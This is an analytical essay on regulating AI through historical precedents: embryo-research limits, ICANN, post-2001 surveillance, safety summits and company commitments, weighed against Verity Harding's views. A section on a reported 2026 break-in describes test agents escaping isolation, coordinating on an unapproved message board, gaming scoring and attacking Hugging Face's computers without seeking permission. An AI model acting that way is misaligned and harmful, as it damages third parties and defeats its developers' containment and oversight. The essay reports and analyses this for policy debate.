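The worst problem is that a fixed amount of computation does not correspond to a fixed level of capability. A fourteen-day embryo is no more developed today than it was in 1990, but engineers keep finding ways to use computation more efficiently, so a model trained with 10²⁷ operations three years from now will be more capable than one trained with 10²⁷ operations today. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work for longer on each question, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. Parliament would have to keep lowering the limit, and a limit that changes every year loses much of what made Warnock's attractive.

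The alternative is to ban the feared result directly, and a recent British example shows the problem with doing so. In autumn 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. His reasons were that the country lacked the data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced language models. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, put this claim to lawyers. One said the minister was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but has probably committed no crime. Another noted that superintelligence "is not a defined legal concept". A ban on it would have the defect Warnock wanted to avoid, because experts would disagree about whether anyone had reached it.

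### British and European law

The closest equivalent in force to the day limit on embryo research is a computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties to test the model and report serious incidents. Exceeding the threshold is legal, which makes it easier to adjust. The Act also bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. For much else it relies on broad requirements. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Protecting the public from 'lawless AI'*, thinks the hard part is turning "motherhood and apple pie" principles like fairness into enforceable standards.

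*From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that Britain has mostly told its existing regulators to deal with AI where people use it, with a light touch. A lawyer told Breese that British law contains "nothing framed specifically at frontier models", the most advanced systems. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", though the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to develop a global code on AI.

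Harding's documented comments are more about who should make these rules than about what any law should contain. In 2020 she argued that analysts were neglecting the EU's potential influence over AI. Harding (2023), in *What The Beatles can teach us about AI*, criticised the British government for planning an AI safety summit with several AI companies, few civil society groups and no business leaders from sectors such as healthcare or finance. She warned of a backlash if those building AI assumed they had everyone else's support. These comments fit a regime written into law after wide consultation better than a light-touch one, but they fall well short of endorsing the EU's Act.

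Britain's medicines regulator set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported in September 2026 and resembles the Warnock Committee more closely than that summit did. According to ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy institutions, which is almost exactly Harding's argument. Restricting the inquiry to healthcare also partly answers Chesterman's objection, because medicine has clearer purposes than AI in general. The IVF precedent, if it applies to AI at all, probably applies one sector at a time.

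### The internet and the founding of ICANN

Harding gives Al Gore a large part in her account of the early internet. As a senator he sponsored the High Performance Computing Act of 1991, which put federal money into faster networks and research centres. Programmers at one of those centres, in Illinois, wrote Mosaic, the browser that first brought large numbers of people to the web. As vice-president from 1993, Gore promoted the network as a public good that private companies would build. Harding connects this with President Bill Clinton's "Third Way", which tried to combine free markets with active government.

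Computers on the internet find each other by number, but people use names, so somebody has to keep a master list of which organisation runs each ending, such as .com or .uk. If two rival lists existed, the same address could lead to different places. By the late 1990s, Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, had looked after the list for years under contracts with the US government, while a single company had the exclusive right to sell .com names. Businesses, engineers and foreign governments all complained about this arrangement. The Clinton administration decided to pass the job to a new non-profit body, ICANN, which was founded in September 1998.

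ICANN uses multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society make rules together. Anyone may join a working group that drafts a policy on a subject such as what happens when a domain name expires. The group publishes its draft for comment and looks for broad agreement. A council representing different interests, including the firms that sell names and the people who use them, votes on the result and sends it to ICANN's board. Governments sit on a separate committee that advises the board, which can reject the advice if it explains why. ICANN then writes the policy into its contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names, and it can bar a company from the business for breaking its contract.

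The dispute over .amazon shows how much power this gives governments. Amazon applied for the name in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected on behalf of the region, the governments' committee advised against the application, and the board turned it down in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that the board had not properly justified its decision. Two years later the board let the application go ahead, whereas in a treaty negotiation Brazil could have refused to sign.

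The United States kept a final check on changes to the master list until 2016. In 2014 it announced that it would give this up, provided no government or intergovernmental body took its place. ICANN's participants spent two years designing new safeguards, including a power to remove the board. Senator Ted Cruz and others argued that the plan would help authoritarian governments censor the internet. The contract still lapsed on 1 October 2016, and the internet continued to work.

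Harding admires all this as the work of "normal people in meeting rooms" and hopes for a similarly independent international body for AI. But the meetings are less open than they look. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, Hendrix mentions a wiki that lists close to 200 acronyms for the bodies, documents and gatherings involved. People whose employers pay them to learn these have a large advantage.

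The more serious reply is that ICANN's scope is too narrow. The Morning Star reviewer writes that ICANN regulates internet addresses and not what people do with the internet, which is "a much bigger can of worms". Chesterman likewise calls its remit "exceptionally narrow". ICANN can assign .amazon to a retailer, but it can't regulate how the retailer treats its workers or uses its customers' data.

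ICANN's narrow job also gave it an authority that would be hard to reproduce. Almost everyone online wants to use the same master list, because a separate one would cut them off from everybody else, so companies obey ICANN. An AI model doesn't need to be on a shared list to work. An AI body could use ICANN's methods for technical matters that developers already want to agree on, such as a common format for reporting accidents or labelling AI-made images. It would need legal backing to enforce rules that some developers would rather break.

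### Surveillance and "shattered trust"

Harding gives the internet a second chapter to cover what went wrong. Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, widening the government's powers of investigation. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used one section of the act to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, showing who rang whom, when, and for how long. Under another programme, Prism, the agency obtained emails and other data from companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The public learned of both programmes in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave secret documents to journalists.

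Harding was close to these events. She had advised Nick Clegg, who that April had blocked a British bill that would have made internet companies store records of their customers' web use. She joined Google in the year of the disclosures.

A special court approved the phone programme and congressional committees received briefings on it, but this oversight was secret, and the court normally heard only the government's side. Jim Sensenbrenner, the Patriot Act's main author in the House of Representatives, later said that Congress had never intended the act to allow collection on that scale. In 2014 an official privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, so the democracy did correct itself, but only after somebody had broken the law to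 tell the public about the programme.

Companies were collecting far more data than the NSA, mostly legally. In 1997 the Clinton administration had adopted the principle that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce. The same thinking led to ICANN and left companies largely free to decide what to do with their customers' data. Many offered free services and earned their money by tracking users to sell advertising. In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had acquired data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. Government surveillance through Prism depended on commercial surveillance, since it could draw only on data that companies had already stored.

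Harding concludes that AI "is being built in an environment of shattered trust" between citizens and governments, between governments and powerful companies, and between liberal democracy and authoritarianism. This makes her other precedents harder to repeat. A firm limit reassures people only if they believe somebody will enforce it, and Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes British trust in government and companies on AI as low.

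The American government's failure after 2001 also shows, as IVF and ICANN could not, that a government can be bad at restraining itself. It had to do so in an emergency, with the relevant facts classified, whereas Parliament's limits on embryo research applied to other people's laboratories. Governments now use AI heavily for policing, intelligence and war, so a public inquiry and a licensing authority for companies would cover only part of the problem. Even the EU's AI Act, the most ambitious law of its kind, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

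## Extinction risk, company promises and the public's say

Harding's historical cases are about what people might do with a technology, such as putting bombs in orbit, experimenting on embryos or collecting phone records. Many AI researchers also fear that a very capable system could pursue aims nobody gave it, escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. This is the best-known form of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Harding has said flatly that it will not happen.

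### What Harding says about extinction

In *Beware the Squirrel*, Harding (2023) complained that ChatGPT had revived a fear of AI causing human extinction, which she had been hearing about since 2016 and had thought "largely confined to the fringe". She wrote that superintelligent systems "are not going to cause human extinction", though she admitted that this was a risky claim to make. She argued that the idea had very little evidence behind it, that many AI experts rejected it, and that its advocates had failed to explain "how it would be possible, really, in the physical world". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Linkpost Beware the Squirrel by Verity Harding* quotes the main passages of her essay.

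She still worried about AI because she expected people to use it where it does not work, where a person ought to decide, or in ways that upset the relationship between a democratic government and its citizens.

Her second complaint was that talk of extinction takes money from work on those problems. Technology companies give their ethics and safety teams a fraction of what they give product teams, so independent research depends heavily on philanthropists and governments. If those funders decide that long-term risk matters most, she argued, research on more urgent problems loses support. Critics reply that this is not a zero-sum game, but she wrote that it is.

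A foundation with a fixed budget has less to spend on other research if it spends more on extreme risks. This trade-off is less clear for the whole field, because fear of extreme risks also brought in new money. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and it is far from clear that the money would otherwise have gone to research on biased hiring software.

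Harding also objects to comparing AI with the atomic bomb. BCG Henderson Institute, in its list of topics for her interview, describes the comparison as "counterproductive". Critics of extinction talk often go further and say that companies encourage the fear because it makes them look indispensable, though the warning could be true even if companies profit from it. Harding's documented claim is narrower. She told Khalili that arms-race talk gives the big AI companies power by implying that only they understand the technology and only they should be in charge of it. She also predicted that such talk would end in "excessive government control". She was criticizing the arms-race framing there, not the fear of extinction, and she did not single out security agencies.

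### The case for putting extinction first

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harm from systems already in use, such as discrimination, while those in AI safety mostly study how to keep control of more capable systems. The two groups have quarrelled for years over priorities and funding, and Harding sympathises more with the ethics researchers. She praised the "hard grind" of getting people to take bias and accountability seriously. She was much harsher about effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, whom she described as dominant in AI safety. At worst, she wrote, their concern for the distant future meant ignoring every effect of AI except extinction. She objects to ranking extinction first but does not oppose safety research, since she wanted independent funding for "AI ethics and safety research".

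Thirteen days after her essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside ...". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and Harding's former boss, signed it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng did not share the fear, but he acknowledged in a newsletter titled *Existential Risk?* that scientists he respected had signed. The fear was therefore not confined to the fringe, though the signatures do not show how extinction would happen.

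In *Big bang, low bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that a risk can justify action without a full explanation, because "the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar" for taking it seriously. Harding had considered a version of this argument, in which AI has a 0.01 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. In a population of eight billion, that is an expected 800,000 deaths, about two-thirds of the number killed on the world's roads in a year. She replied that people with a passion for the subject were welcome to study it, which is a weak answer to the arithmetic. A better answer is that somebody has to justify the 0.01 per cent, since anyone can attach a small probability to an imagined disaster and get a large expected death toll.

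A researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, makes the stronger claim in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This shows that extinction would be worse than anything else on the list, but whether the next pound should go towards preventing it also depends on how likely extinction is and whether anyone knows how to make it less likely.

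### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provided new evidence about how AI might get out of control. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an automated system had breached some of its computers, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the system was its own, according to Willison (2026).

OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could hack. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The journalist Ezra Klein and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board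 member, noted in an interview that the agents never asked a human whether any of this was allowed (quoted in Fowler, *Fragments*, 2026).

OpenAI's agents did something their developer had not sanctioned, which has no close parallel in Harding's precedents. A rocket either goes where engineers send it or fails. An embryo develops without instructions, but on a timetable that embryologists know, which is why a limit counted in days could work. The rules on space and embryos prohibited certain actions and relied on people knowing when they were taking them.

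Harding's broader idea, that human choices shape technology, holds up better. OpenAI chose to run the test and decided how to isolate and monitor the agents. California sued the company in November, and the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate precautions. A licensing authority like the one that regulates British embryo research could require better precautions. It would have to check that developers can detect and stop behaviour they never asked for, just as inspectors check that dangerous viruses can't escape from a laboratory.

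The break-in also weakens two of Harding's claims from 2023. She wanted to know how AI could escape control in the physical world, and the break-in provides part of the answer, because agents got out of a test environment, cooperated in their hundreds and attacked another company's real computers. This is still very far from killing everyone, and the agents were apparently trying to find out how their work would be graded. But "very little evidence, if any" is no longer a fair description. The case also doesn't fit her picture of long-term risk competing with present harm, since the attack was a present harm and better containment would have prevented it while also helping against anything worse.

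Harding wrote her essay three years before the break-in and spoke to Khalili the month before it, so neither the essay nor the conversation shows what she thinks of it.

### Summits and existing institutions

Governments discussed extreme risks from AI at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. Harding had already criticised the planned guest list for favouring AI companies over civil society and other businesses.

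On the summit's opening day, Cambridge University published an interview with Harding in which she did not mention the summit. She said the world did not need "lots of new institutions" and that governments should make better use of what they had. Her example was the OECD expert network she had belonged to, whose AI principles the G20 group of large economies adopted in 2019. She blamed the "egos and priorities" of national leaders for much of the lack of progress since.

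Governments did not take this advice. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, which became a series, with meetings in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The series also moved away from its original subject. The Paris meeting was called the "AI Action Summit" and the New Delhi meeting the "AI Impact Summit". Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration in Paris. Harding's view of these later meetings, if she has given one publicly, is not well known.

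The drift supports her suspicion of new processes that depend on whichever leader is hosting. She prefers the OECD, which can agree on principles but has no staff testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities, as the British institute was set up to do. Her preference is also in tension with her hope for an independent international AI body modelled on ICANN, because that body would be a new institution.

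### Company promises

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. They also said they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. No regulator enforces these promises.

Harding has no documented verdict on the Seoul commitments. Her general view of self-governance is that large companies can be thoughtful about what they release, but that independently funded research should still act as a check on their power. Chesterman notes that she draws on her own experience when she says that compromise and humility are scarce in the technology industry. That experience includes the Partnership on AI and DeepMind Ethics & Society, neither of which had any known power to stop a product.

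The first industry response to the break-in followed the same pattern. The chip company Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations that pledged to share security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort to protect open-source models from regulation. The alliance did have a practical grievance, since Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones.

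Anthropic and OpenAI later went further. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

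This is a much stronger check than anything Harding helped to set up at DeepMind, because outsiders can now look inside a company and tell the public what they find. But comparing the companies to banks makes them seem more accountable than they are. A bank is legally required to admit its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose and invited theirs. The evaluators also have no known authority to stop a release, so their reports will restrain a company only if a government, a court or its customers act on them.

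Some of this may become law. After the break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot", according to a reporter quoted in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

### Who gets a say

Harding wants wider participation in decisions about AI, rather than leaving them to its makers. *AI Needs You* argues that democratic societies can let "a myriad of citizens" shape the technology. She told BCG Henderson Institute that it is harmful to present AI as too complex for non-experts. Her best evidence that non-experts can deal with such a subject is the Warnock Committee, which was led by a philosopher. In the Cambridge interview, she said that diplomacy on AI should draw on the people AI will affect most as well as those who build it.

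Harding is less clear about how much power members of the public should have. In her histories, they send evidence to an inquiry or join an ICANN working group, and then Parliament or ICANN's board makes the decision and chooses how much weight to give their input. None of her cases includes a public vote on the technology.

Chesterman's complaint about Harding's reliance on exceptional leaders matters because, if participation works only under a sympathetic leader, citizens who have the wrong one can do little but wait for another. Harding writes that the United States currently lacks the political will to lead on AI. When the singer Bono wanted American money to fight AIDS in Africa, the investor Warren Buffett advised him to appeal to the country's greatness rather than its conscience, and Harding proposes the same approach for AI. Chesterman sees little hope of that under Donald Trump,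 who began his second term by rolling back his predecessor's executive order on AI.

The history of IVF supports Harding's argument more strongly than her focus on Mary Warnock and Margaret Thatcher suggests. Scientists and patients without the power of a president or prime minister helped to save embryo research through an organised campaign with a clear goal.

The Morning Star reviewer's main objection also concerns organisation. The reviewer, a member of the lecturers' union UCU, argues that Harding's "we" means official society and that the labour movement gets "zero mentions". The book describes how Amazon treats its workers but leaves out their unions. The omission is serious. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, has drafted its own bill on AI at work. Unions can also force a decision without waiting to be invited to an inquiry. In 2023 American screenwriters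 went on strike for nearly five months and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. But the contract covers only screenwriters, and most people AI will affect have no union to bargain for them.

Employees of AI companies have also petitioned for slower development, and Altman called their petition "very important". But Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes employee-led groups with far smaller budgets than the political funds to which technology leaders have given tens of millions of dollars.

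### The votes on data centres

American voters have acted more directly by voting against the data centres that AI runs on. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict data centres on local ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists electricity bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' complaints.

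This example is not Harding's. She mentions activism against data centres only in passing, in a 2026 newsletter, *Does AI have a 'cool' problem?*, which is mainly about AI's unpopularity with young people. She suggests that companies may lose future customers and recruits, but also notes that even the groups most hostile to AI are using it more.

The votes are still a useful test of her argument, because politicians followed the public, which needed neither a great leader nor expertise in AI. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported in August that candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from projects their own leaders had courted for years. By then, local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects, according to Brookings.

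But a local refusal often doesn't stop a data centre from being built. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against one linked to Amazon after weeks of public pressure over water. According to State of AI's *AI infrastructure politics*, the project went ahead anyway, with the help of the surrounding county and a state utility approval. Even where a refusal holds, a company can build in another town. The November ballots were also about land, power and water, and gave voters no say over which models companies train, how they test them or when they release them.
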